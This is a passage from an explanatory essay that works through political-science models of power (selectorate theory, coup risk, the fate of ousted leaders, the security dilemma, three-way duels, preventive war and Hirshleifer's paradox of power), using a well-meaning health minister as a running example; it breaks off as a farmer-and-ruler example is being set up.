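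Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader who can spend $1,000 either on a public good worth $20 to each resident or on payments to her backers. If she needs 10 backers, she can pay each of them $100, so they prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can pay each of them only $10, so they prefer the public good. At 50 backers, the two options are worth the same to them. The number of residents doesn't affect this calculation. Even if the public good were worth a total of $20 million to a million residents, a leader who needed 10 backers would still have to give them money instead.

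The size of the selectorate matters because a backer who deserts to a challenger may not keep a place in the next coalition. The challenger needs the deserters to win, but afterwards he can choose a new coalition, and in the model each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being in it. Backers with many possible replacements therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards.

Suppose a leader needs 10 backers and pays each of them g dollars a year, and a challenger offers each of them $100 for the first year. Backers discount each year's delay by 10%, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Staying loyal is then worth g/(1 − 0.9), or 10g. Deserting is worth $100 now plus a W/S chance of receiving g in every later year, or 100 + 9g × W/S in total, where W is the number of backers a leader needs and S is the number of people they can be chosen from. The leader is safe if g is at least 100/(10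 − 9W/S), so a leader with a smaller W/S can pay each backer less.

| Size of selectorate | Chance of a place in the next coalition | Payment to each backer | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| 20 | 50% | $18 | $818 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $10 | $899 |

How much good a well-meaning ruler can do therefore varies a great deal. With 10 backers and no possible replacements, even a kind ruler has nothing left to spend on anyone else. If she spends the $1,000 on the public good anyway, her backers get $20 each and leave for the challenger who offers them $100. *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular version of the theory, gives rulers a rule against this, which *Selectorate theory* summarises as not taking your friends' money and giving it to the masses.

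A leader with the same 10 backers and a selectorate of 1,000 can spend $899 as she likes. If the public good can be bought in part, that is enough to give every resident a benefit worth about $18. A selfish leader could put the money in a foreign bank instead. With 100 backers, the challenger's best offer is the public good, which backers who desert the leader would enjoy whether or not they kept their places in the new coalition. To match that offer, the leader has to spend her whole budget, so residents get the full $20 whatever her motives.

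In this simple version, a good ruler has the most freedom when her coalition is small and its members have many possible replacements, and her goodness matters least when the coalition is large. She could enlarge the coalition to protect residents from a worse successor, but this would probably shorten her time in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson observe that leaders have more trouble staying in power where good policy also wins political support. An altruist should often accept this risk, since the public loses little if her successor has to provide the same public goods.

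King Leopold II is often used to illustrate the theory. *Building blocks of politics*, an online introduction to it, describes his reign in Belgium, which brought limits on child labour, a right to strike and votes for more people. In the Congo, which he also ruled, his mercenaries forced people to gather rubber, and cut off the hands of those who missed their quotas. He depended on many supporters in Belgium but few in the Congo. However, one reader replied that Leopold may simply have been a cruel man who behaved himself where he had to. He may also have cared about Belgians and not about Africans. His case alone can't show how much of the difference came from institutions.

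### Tests of the theory

The 2003 book supported the theory with statistical comparisons between countries. These were difficult to interpret because countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, and the correlation between measures of coalition size and democracy is about 0.8. Showing that coalition size itself matters requires separating its effect from that of democracy in general.

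Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how the book controlled for democracy. The calculations used only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition and selectorate size could not predict. Clarke and Stone proved that this produced the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out, so any effect the two shared was attributed to coalition size. When they used the full scores, 28 of the book's 70 results lost statistical significance and another 5 reversed direction. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending instead of higher. The book had also estimated that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged to be more than four times too high. A few results became stronger, including those for measles immunity and the number of doctors.

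In their reply, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Smith accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion, and they offered new tests in which coalition size still predicted what governments provide. Other critics have called the original measures of W and S crude. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, propose measuring the coalition by the population share of the ethnic groups represented in government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built another measure and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. They present the comparison as evidence for their measure, but an independent test would be more persuasive because both of them helped invent the theory.

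Bausch (2017), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, avoided the problem of correlated institutions by creating institutions in a laboratory. Group leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to reward particular people. The experiment is evidence for the incentive the theory describes, but it left out the ideologies, armies and histories that real governments have.

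Coalition size may not be enough to explain how long a regime lasts either. *Who Rules?* (2025), which covers 1789 to 2020, tests the social diversity of a regime's supporters alongside their number. The evidence that leaders reward the people they depend on is stronger than the evidence that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects. The first claim matters more for a well-meaning ruler, because it means that she too will have to reward her supporters before she can help anyone else.

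### Loyalty, competence and coups

Selectorate theory assumes that a leader knows what her backers think of her. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) that dictators usually don't. People who fear a ruler hide their opposition, so the more he frightens them, the less he can tell who would support him in a crisis. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can respond by paying more for loyalty than he would if he knew which payments were unnecessary. Fear also keeps people from giving him honest advice.

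A dictator's supporters have reason to doubt his promises. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, argues that a dictator who cannot commit to leaving loyal friends unharmed will be in permanent danger from both them and outside rivals. Even if he sincerely promises to share power, no court can enforce the promise, so officials who expect a purge have a reason to join a plot against him before it happens.

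Plots of this kind are the main way dictators fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of the government, the security forces or the ruler's own circle removed 205 of the 303 whose fate he could establish. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. These figures leave out dictators who died naturally in office or left it under the constitution, so they don't give the risk of a coup in any one year.

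One precaution against betrayal is to appoint less competent aides. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a competent vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging whether a plot against his master would succeed. Weak and vulnerable dictators therefore have the most reason to choose mediocre viziers.

An altruist would also count the good done after she loses power, which can change whom she should appoint. Suppose the minister can choose between two deputies. With the competent one, the ministry produces 100 units, but there is a 30 per cent chance that he will push her out and take over. With the loyal one, it produces 75, and the chance that someone pushes her out is only 5 per cent. In either case, the ministry would produce 40 under her successor. If she counts only what happens under her own leadership, the competent deputy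 is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the loyal one 0.95 × 75 = 71.25, so she picks the loyal one. If she also counts what patients get under her successor, the figures are 82 and 73.25, and she should pick the competent one. She should choose the loyal deputy only if the ministry would produce less than 5 after she was pushed out.

A ruler who fears his army can also resort to coup-proofing, which means organising the armed forces so that no part of them can seize power. He may put relatives in command, transfer officers before they gain a following, and create a second force to watch the first. The second force costs the country money, and these measures weaken its defence because they make it hard for officers to cooperate against an enemy as well as against the ruler.

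Purges can also provoke the revolts they are meant to prevent. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, recounts how Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, turned on his inner circle in 1978 as the economy failed and the army became restless. After his deputy, General Adrisi, was in a suspicious car accident, Adrisi's supporters in two regiments rebelled. Amin crushed the revolt and sent soldiers into Tanzania after the survivors who had fled there. This started a war, and Tanzanian troops drove him from power the following year. According to observers, Amin had invaded mainly to deal with the threat from his own army.

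### What happens to leaders who lose office

How much leaders will sacrifice to keep power depends partly on what they expect to happen to them without it. Goemans collected data on 2,130 leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, including how each left office and what happened to them over the following year. He counted an exit as regular if it followed the country's rules, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. Irregular exits broke those rules, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations.

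About 8 per cent of the leaders who left office in a regular way were exiled, imprisoned or killed as punishment. Among those who left in an irregular way, 80 per cent were: 41 per cent were exiled, 22 per cent were imprisoned and 18 per cent were killed (the parts add up to 81 because of rounding). Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because an assassination counts as both an irregular exit and a death. Brutal leaders may also be more likely both to provoke a coup and to be punished for their crimes afterwards, so the irregular exit may not be the cause of all the punishment.

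Exile is also less final than death or prison. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, traced 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014 and found that 58 per cent returned home, after an average of about six and a half years away. Makarios III, whom a coup drove out of Cyprus in 1974, was back as president within five months, but Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia died in Saudi Arabia eight years after his fall. Kubota and colleagues conclude that exile does not generally work as a punishment. They later published their dataset in a journal article, *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025). Even without counting exile, about 40 per cent of irregular exits ended in prison or death, several times the 8 per cent of regular exits that ended in exile, prison or death.

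Leaders who expect to be punished after losing power may do great harm to others to avoid it. Goemans found that fear of punishment explained why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. A wish to stay in office did not explain this by itself, because many leaders lose office without losing their freedom.

An altruistic minister should limit what she spends on staying in office. If she produces 100 before this upkeep and the other candidate would produce 40, she should spend at most 60, because beyond that the public would do better under him. A minister who expects to go to prison if she loses office may be willing to spend all 100. She may still care about patients, but she now has a strong personal reason to stay that conflicts with their interests.

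### Saving influence for later

Officials often keep their influence by staying silent about decisions they disagree with, so that colleagues will listen to them when something more important comes up. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, called this the effectiveness trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials who had doubts about the war kept quiet to remain effective, and many of them kept quiet again at the next decision.

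Waiting to use power can be sensible. Suppose an official's influence grows by 10 per cent a year if she does not use it, and each year she has a 5 per cent chance of losing her post and all her influence with it. A year's delay multiplies the expected value of her influence by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, so she should wait. After 20 years the expected value is 2.4 times its starting value, although she has only a 36 per cent chance of still holding the post. If the yearly chance of losing the post were 10 per cent, the multiplier would be 0.99 and she should act now.

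If the figures do not change, the same calculation favors waiting every year. An official who always follows it never uses her influence, and would have done more good by acting in year 5, 10 or 20. She can avoid this by deciding in advance when to stop waiting, for instance by choosing a date, or a kind of decision that she will oppose whatever the consequences for her. Telling a colleague helps, since a private deadline is easy to move.

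Rulers may not become more generous once they are secure. In a message quoted in the discussion of *Building blocks of politics*, Bueno de Mesquita described a newer model in which leaders learn only gradually whom they can trust. In that model, the longer leaders stay in power, the less likely a coup or revolution becomes, and the less they spend on public goods. He reported that the data agreed, though the paper was still under review at the time. This is a result about rulers in general, and a well-meaning one could be an exception. But if she waits to help people until her position is secure, she will no longer have one of the reasons other rulers help, which is the risk of losing power.

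### How regular succession lowers the cost

Leaders have to give up the most to keep power in systems where losing it is dangerous. Where they leave office at known times and under known rules, they have less to fear from leaving, and their opponents can wait for the next election instead of organising a coup. A minister who can go back to practising medicine doesn't need a private army for protection or a deputy too mediocre to be a rival.

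Baturo argues in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* that leaders give up their posts partly because of the prospect of a later career and partly because democratic rules constrain them. Lenient treatment after office may also make leaders more willing to leave. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) report in *Introducing Archigos* that in the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s, new democracies were more likely to fail where autocrats had been punished after leaving office. But the punished autocrats may have been the worst ones, with the most damaged countries, so the punishment may not have caused the failures. Leniency can also deny justice to an autocrat's victims.

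A dictator cannot get these benefits just by announcing a retirement date. Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies. He thinks formal bodies such as politburos and ruling councils can still help. When these bodies meet regularly and follow fixed rules, the ruler's allies can see whether he is keeping the agreement, and are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding.

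Elections also require upkeep. Candidates have to raise money and please local interests, and a minister who may lose her post in two years has little reason to start a programme that takes ten. The director therefore spends 30 of her 100 units on upkeep even in a country with peaceful successions. In a country where ministers had to buy off generals and watch their deputies, her upkeep might rise to 65. The ministry would then yield 35 and the hospital 8, for a total of 43, and she should refuse the post.

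## How strength can provoke attack

So far, the minister has had to keep the support of people who could remove her, such as the prime minister's allies. People whose support she doesn't need may also react to her power. Suppose parliament gives her the right to take over any hospital she considers badly run. She plans to use it on two dangerous hospitals, but before she signs any order, the directors of forty good ones make her job harder by hiring lawyers, hiding their reserves and looking for someone to replace her.

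The directors know from the law what the minister is able to do, but they can't be sure what she intends. She says she will take over only two hospitals, but a minister who planned to take over all of them would say the same.

### Judging others by what they could do

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes this problem among states. In the security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any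 nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey's argument half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German trade and colonies in a quarrel.

Sincere good intentions do not remove the dilemma, because they may not last. Leaders change their minds, and they cannot bind their successors.

The more people would suffer from misplaced trust, the surer they need to be before they trust someone. In the earlier game between two neighbours, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that one gets 0 and the other gets 40. If q is the chance that the other will be friendly, friendliness is worth 50q and aggression is worth 40q + 20(1 − q), so a neighbour should be friendly if q is above 2/3. Now suppose one neighbour buys a bulldozer, and the other would get −40 instead of 0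 for being friendly to an aggressive owner. The other should then be friendly only if q is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A neighbour who was 75 per cent sure the owner would be friendly would have been friendly before the purchase but should be aggressive after it, even though the owner's character has not changed.

The political scientist Stephen Walt studied the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and concluded that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends. A good agent can therefore alarm people more or less depending on how it gains power. A minister who asks for money for vaccines will frighten fewer hospital directors than one who asks for the right to dismiss them,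 even if both measures would save the same number of lives.

### The three-way duel

Being the strongest can be dangerous even when everyone is equally hostile to everyone else. *Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) describes a puzzle in which Smith, Brown and Jones fight with pistols. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 per cent of the time and Jones 50 per cent, and all three know this. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing one shot each in that order until only one is alive. Each may aim wherever he likes.

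Jones does best to miss on purpose while both of the others are alive. If he shot Brown, Smith would kill him with the next bullet. If he shot Smith, Brown would have the first shot in a duel against him. To work out such duels, let f(x, y) be the chance that a player with hit rate x wins when he fires first at a player with hit rate y. He wins at once with probability x, and if both miss, they are back where they started. So f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives

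f(x, y) = x/(x + y − xy)

If Jones shot Smith, Brown would fire next and beat Jones with probability 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, leaving Jones only a 1/9 chance. If Jones fires into the ground instead, Smith and Brown shoot at each other, since each would rather face Jones afterwards. Once one of them dies, Jones gets the first shot at the survivor.

The lots therefore only decide whether Smith or Brown fires first. If Smith fires first, he kills Brown, and Jones gets one shot at Smith, which gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of winning. If Brown fires first, he has a 0.8 probability of killing Smith, after which Jones fires first at Brown and wins with probability 5/9. With probability 0.2, Brown misses, Smith kills Brown, and Jones again gets one shot at Smith.

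| Chance of surviving | Smith (100%) | Brown (80%) | Jones (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith fires before Brown | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Brown fires before Smith | 10% | 35.6% | 54.4% |
| Average | 30% | 17.8% | 52.2% |

The worst shot is more likely to survive than the other two players combined. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives general formulas for a version of this game in which the players shoot at one another's balloons.

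Smith would be more likely to survive if an injury reduced his hit rate to 40 per cent and the others knew it. He would then be the worst shot, Brown and Jones would fire at each other, and Ferguson's formulas put his chance of surviving at 49 per cent instead of 30. By the inclusion argument, Smith's skill should not hurt him, because he can miss on purpose and so do anything a worse marksman can do. But a healthy Smith cannot get the same result by missing six shots in ten, because Brown knows that Smith could stop missing at any time.

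The figures depend on the rules. If the players have to try to hit someone, each aims at their most accurate opponent, and the chances become 24.2 per cent for Smith, 31.1 for Brown and 44.7 for Jones. If they draw lots before every shot, Jones can no longer count on firing first in the final duel, so he does better to shoot at Smith than into the ground. The chances are then 29.0, 34.8 and 36.2 per cent. Jones has the best chance in all three versions, and Smith has the worst in two of them. Archetti (2011) suggests that biologists could learn from this "survival of the weakest", since they have long wondered why stronger types do not drive weaker ones out of a population.

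A more important assumption is that only one player can win. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) reports on work by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, who found that players with unlimited bullets may all survive because nobody wants to fire first. If Smith and the others are content to live alongside one another, all three can hold their fire and be certain of surviving, whereas killing Brown would expose Smith to a 50 per cent chance of death. In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, by contrast, the players all receive nothing if they all refuse to shoot. Whether strength is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the others think they can coexist with the strong player. For example, hospital directors who expect to keep their posts have less reason to unite against a powerful minister than the minister's rivals for the post of prime minister do.

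### Attacking a rival before it grows

Brown shoots at Smith because of what Smith can do now. A weak agent can also provoke an attack if others expect it to become strong. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from gaining strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why two rational states might fight such a war even though a peaceful bargain would leave both better off.

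The idea holds in a simple two-year case. Two countries dispute a stake worth 1 a year. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the stake for the rest of the two years. The rising country would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year.

The declining country expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 from attacking now. To prevent this, the rising country can offer at most the whole stake for this year, which is worth 1. Next year the declining country would expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so the rising country can leave it just 0.1 of the stake. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining country, so it attacks.

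If p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning this year and next, and a war costs the declining country c, it attacks when

2(1 − p₁) − c > 1 + (1 − p₂) − c

which simplifies to p₂ > 2p₁. It attacks if the rising country's chance will more than double, however generous today's offer is.

The war is wasteful, because dividing the stake 30 to 70 in both years would give the rising country 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, and the declining one 1.4 instead of 1.3. But nobody can hold the rising country to that division next year, when it will be able to get 0.9. Fearon stresses that the declining country fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would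 have given it great bargaining power.

In Fearon's own model the dispute has no end, and each year counts for δ times as much as the year before. The declining country attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, the stake is worth 10 in total. If the rising country's chance of winning again goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the declining country would rather fight now, even with war losses of 5. Fighting now would leave it with an expected 7 − 5 = 2. By next year it would be too weak for war to be worthwhile and would lose the whole stake from then on, so peace is worth only the 1 it can get this year. A long rivalry makes the problem worse because one year's concessions are small compared with the value of all the later years.

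Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that writers had treated separately, including preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over land that would make its owner stronger. Under Fearon's formula, if c is small and δ is 0.9, the declining country tolerates a rise of up to about 11 per cent a year in the rising country's chance of winning. At that rate the rising country needs ten years to get from 0.3 to 0.8, and in the meantime it has to leave the declining country nearly the whole stake.

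Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 fits the model fairly well. German leaders expected Russian military power to keep growing, and a stronger Russia could have pressed Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. But Fearon doubts that this fear started the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

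### What a rising agent with good aims would have to prove

A declining side may attack a rising one even if it knows that the riser means well. In Fearon's model, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and the declining side can still have a reason to attack. The rising side only has to want more of the disputed stake, and an altruist may want that very much.

Suppose the health minister and the transport minister compete for the same money. The transport minister may be sure that the health minister cares about patients, and for that reason may also be sure that she will take his road budget once she can. Proof of her altruism would not reassure him, because he needs to know that her aims will leave him enough of what he cares about, even if she disagrees with him about roads.

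In the two-year case, we can work out how much trust the declining side needs. Suppose it has 0.7 of the stake this year and believes with probability q that the rising side will leave it 0.7 next year too. Otherwise it will get 0.1. Peace is worth 0.7 + 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q), which is at least the 1.3 it expects from war only if q is 5/6 or more. If the rising side hands over the whole stake this year, q only has to be at least 1/3. An early concession can make up for a good deal of distrust, as long as the rising side is able to give up that much.

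A rising state does not prove much about its aims by staying peaceful, because a selfish state also gains from waiting while its position improves. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will not start wars, and they name Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that did. Since some rising states do attack, restraint is some evidence of good aims. If a rival thinks good and selfish aims are equally likely, and expects good rising states always to stay peaceful and selfish ones to do so four times in five, peaceful behaviour raises the probability of good aims only from 50 to 56 per cent.

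Clear evidence of one side's aims can even lead to war, if the other side can't accept them. Powell gives the example of the 1930s, when Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him, and more willing to fight. An altruist whose plans would ruin a rival should not expect to calm the rival by being honest about them.

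A rising agent may do better by giving up some of its future power. In the two-year case, the rising country could limit its strength so that its chance of winning next year is just under 0.6 instead of 0.8. The declining country would then accept the whole stake this year and about 0.3 next year, because this is worth as much to it as war. The rising country would get nothing this year and about 0.7 next year, compared with the 0.5 it expects from the war that its full strength would provoke. Fearon thinks this explains the custom in European diplomacy that a state gaining territory should let its rivals gain some too. The agent could also commit to not using its new strength.

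Even a small transfer of strength can be hard to arrange. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and one of the main reasons was that they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. He attacked, and the two countries fought a bloody war that both had wanted to avoid.

### The paradox of power

Rivals who never go to war may still spend heavily on competing with each other. The economist Jack Hirshleifer noticed that in such contests the poorer side often gains ground on the richer one, and in 1991 he called this the paradox of power. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the fighting decides how they share it. If side 1 spends F₁ on fighting and side 2 spends F₂, side 1's share is

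F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The number m measures how decisive the fighting is. A side that spends twice as much as its rival gets twice as large a share when m is 1, and sixteen times as large a share when m is 4.

Suppose m is 1 and one unit of resources produces one unit of income. If the two sides have R between them, side 1 chooses F₁ to maximize its income, F₁/(F₁ + F₂) × (R − F₁ − F₂), and side 2 chooses F₂ in the same way. If each side has at least R/4, each puts R/4 into fighting. A side with 100 and a side with 60 will therefore each put in 40. They produce 60 and 20 with what remains and share the 80 equally, so each ends with an income of 40 even though one began with two thirds more than the other.

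The poorer side has less to lose by fighting. Whatever it produces goes into a shared pool, and it gets only part of that back, so it prefers to fight for a larger share of what its rival produces.

More resources still help the richer side in this example. If it had 140 instead of 100, each side would spend 50 on fighting and end up with an income of 50. But of the extra 40, only 10 would add to the richer side's income, while 10 would go to the rival and 20 to more fighting. For an altruist, the value of the extra resources therefore depends partly on what the rival does with its gain. If a health minister gains 10 for clinics and a tobacco company gains 10 for advertising, patients may be no better off.

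Decisive fighting favours the richer side. The next table shows the results when one side starts with 100 and the other with 20. In both cases, the poorer side spends everything it has on fighting.

| | Richer side's spending on fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 29 | 42 | 29 |
| m = 4 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The richer side starts with five times as much as the poorer side. When m is 1, the poorer side ends up with more than it started with. When m is 4, the poorer side loses more than half of what it had, and the richer side ends up with about seven times as much as its rival.

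Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested the model in 1998 by having people play such contests in a laboratory. Broadly as the model predicts, poorer players gained on richer ones when fighting was less decisive, and richer players increased their relative advantage when it was more decisive. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentives Hirshleifer described. Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to know how decisive a contest will be. For example, a lobbying campaign may win a department a little more of the budget, or it may abolish the department's rival.

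### Threats against the people an agent cares about

A blackmailer can threaten an agent he doesn't fear, as long as the agent cares about something he can harm and can give him something he wants. Jervis calls the things the agent cares about "hostages". German colonies and trade were hostages that Britain could take in any quarrel, which gave Germany a reason to behave well and Britain a means of coercion.

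Someone who cares about many people can be threatened with harm to any of them. Suppose a criminal threatens to shut down a hospital's computers, which would do patients 30 units of harm, unless a minister gives him money that would otherwise have done 12 units of good. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he will carry out the threat, she expects refusing to do 18 units of harm, so paying looks better to her. An official who cared only about himself could ignore the threat, as long as nobody blamed him for the result.

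Her power is part of the reason for the threat. She cared about patients just as much when she ran a hospital that produced 10 units a year, but she did not have 12 units to hand over. Her becoming minister made it profitable to threaten other hospitals too.

That doesn't mean she should pay. If paying brings two more demands of the same size and she pays those too, she gives up 36 units to avoid an expected loss of 18. A known policy of refusing might prevent all three threats, but people will doubt that she would stick to it while patients suffer. They would more readily believe an official who had the same policy but didn't care about patients.

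Selfish people can be blackmailed too, but a dictator with a guilty secret can hide his papers and surround himself with guards, whereas no minister can put a guard beside every patient. Large powers also have trouble backing down. Jervis observes that a retreat that would look normal for a small state can make a large one look weak and invite further demands. A state also has more to defend as it expands. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he discovered a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India.

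### When strength keeps others from attacking

Strength often prevents attacks, because people don't usually attack someone they expect to lose to. It can also make the strong gentler. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbours are doing before it responds, which makes it less threatening to them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe behind the sea and could take a relaxed view of revolutions on the Continent, while Austria, which had strong powers on every side, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

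Jervis adds that if a state is safe because it is more powerful than most others, it can also exploit them from that position of safety, so they will arm. Strength reassures others best when it protects its holder without helping it to attack. For example, a minister whose budget parliament has guaranteed for five years is hard to bully, but the guarantee gives her no power over anyone else.

Weaker parties may also join a strong one, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Walt thought bandwagoning was less common than uniting against a threat, but he counted the Nazi–Soviet pact and the alignment of several East European states with Germany in the 1930s as examples. His critics regard that decade as evidence against his general claim. A hospital director with no allies may likewise decide that helping the minister is safer than opposing her.

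Smith also has the advantage in the three-way duel if the others are bad enough shots. Suppose Brown hits only 20 per cent of the time and Jones only 10 per cent. Jones now does best to join Brown in firing at Smith, but Smith still survives 77 per cent of the time. Ferguson finds something similar when the players choose their own accuracy one after another. Under one set of rules, the first chooses about 20 per cent and the second about 47. The third then chooses to be a perfect shot and has the best chance of winning, at 42 per cent.

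An agent may therefore be in most danger when it is strong enough to worry its rivals but still weak enough for them to stop. Suppose an agent has strength s, between 0 and 1, and its rivals will lose 100 × s if nobody stops it. They lose 20 if they attack, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − s, so their expected gain from attacking is 100 × s × (1 − s) − 20.

| Agent's strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
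|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' gain from attacking | −11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −11 |

They attack only if s is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At 0.1 the agent is not worth attacking, and at 0.9 an attack would probably fail. An agent with the near-absolute power that Tarsney discusses would have almost nothing to fear from them.

However, the agent cannot count on quick growth to make it safe. The table assumes that rivals consider only its present strength. If they know that its strength will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 next year, an attack today has a 90 per cent chance of saving them 90, so they gain 81 − 20 = 61 by attacking. The prospect of a quick rise therefore brings the danger forward to when the agent is weakest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing to build artificial superintelligence, and claims there is a significant risk of war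 before one of them succeeds.

An agent that grows stronger in secret avoids provoking an attack but also gives up deterrence. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese could not just announce how good their army was, because the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining their plans would have spoiled a surprise attack. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

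Deterrence also costs money every year. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight a war that removes a threat rather than pay forever to guard against it. If guarding costs 1 a year and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total cost is 10. A war that was certain to end the threat at a cost of 8 would be cheaper.

The director can include the risk of attack in her calculation. Suppose that if she becomes minister, there is a one-in-ten chance that frightened rivals will wreck both the ministry's programme and the hospital's, so that neither produces anything. The expected total falls from 108 to 0.9 × 108, or 97.2, which is still far above the 50 if she refuses. Ignoring upkeep, she should refuse the post only if the risk is above about 54 per cent. Subtracting the 30 units of upkeep lowers the total without an attack to 78 and the threshold to about 36 per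 cent.

She can also change the risk of an attack. Suppose that, ignoring upkeep, giving up the right to take over hospitals would reduce her total by 5 units, to 103, but cut the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 2. Her expected total would be 0.98 × 103, or about 100.9. This is 3.7 more than if she kept the right, so she should give it up even though she would have used it well.

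## When a well-meaning agent does better with fewer options

A law against paying ransoms would take an option away from a health minister, but it would protect her patients better than a policy of refusing to pay. Blackmailers would doubt that she would stick to the policy. If her officials would go to prison for releasing the money, however, criminals would have nothing to gain by threatening a hospital's computers.

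An option can hurt its owner because other people expect him to use it, and they act on that expectation. Banks fit time locks to their vaults largely for this reason. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) mentions these locks, along with a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. Without the rule, a student could try to threaten an instructor into raising a grade.

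### The power to bind oneself

Schelling's main example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and faces a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller may also be able to pay the third person to cancel the bet.

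An altruist who cares equally about the buyer and the seller would see no benefit in this, because the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. Promises are different, since both sides can gain from them. The right to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's legal privileges, helps a company borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. Schelling also imagines a kidnapper who wants to let his prisoner go but is afraid that the prisoner will inform the police. The prisoner would gladly give up the option of informing, and may die because he has no way to give it up.

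### A farmer and an honest ruler

A simple game shows how distrust can hurt a ruler with good intentions. A farmer has grain worth 10. He can hide it and keep it, or plant it and harvest 30. An honest ruler would take half the harvest and leave him 15, while a dishonest one would take everything. If the farmer believes there is a probability q that the ruler is honest, he expects 15q from planting, so he plants only if q is above 2/3.

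The next table shows the ruler's income with and without a law that prevents him from taking more than half.

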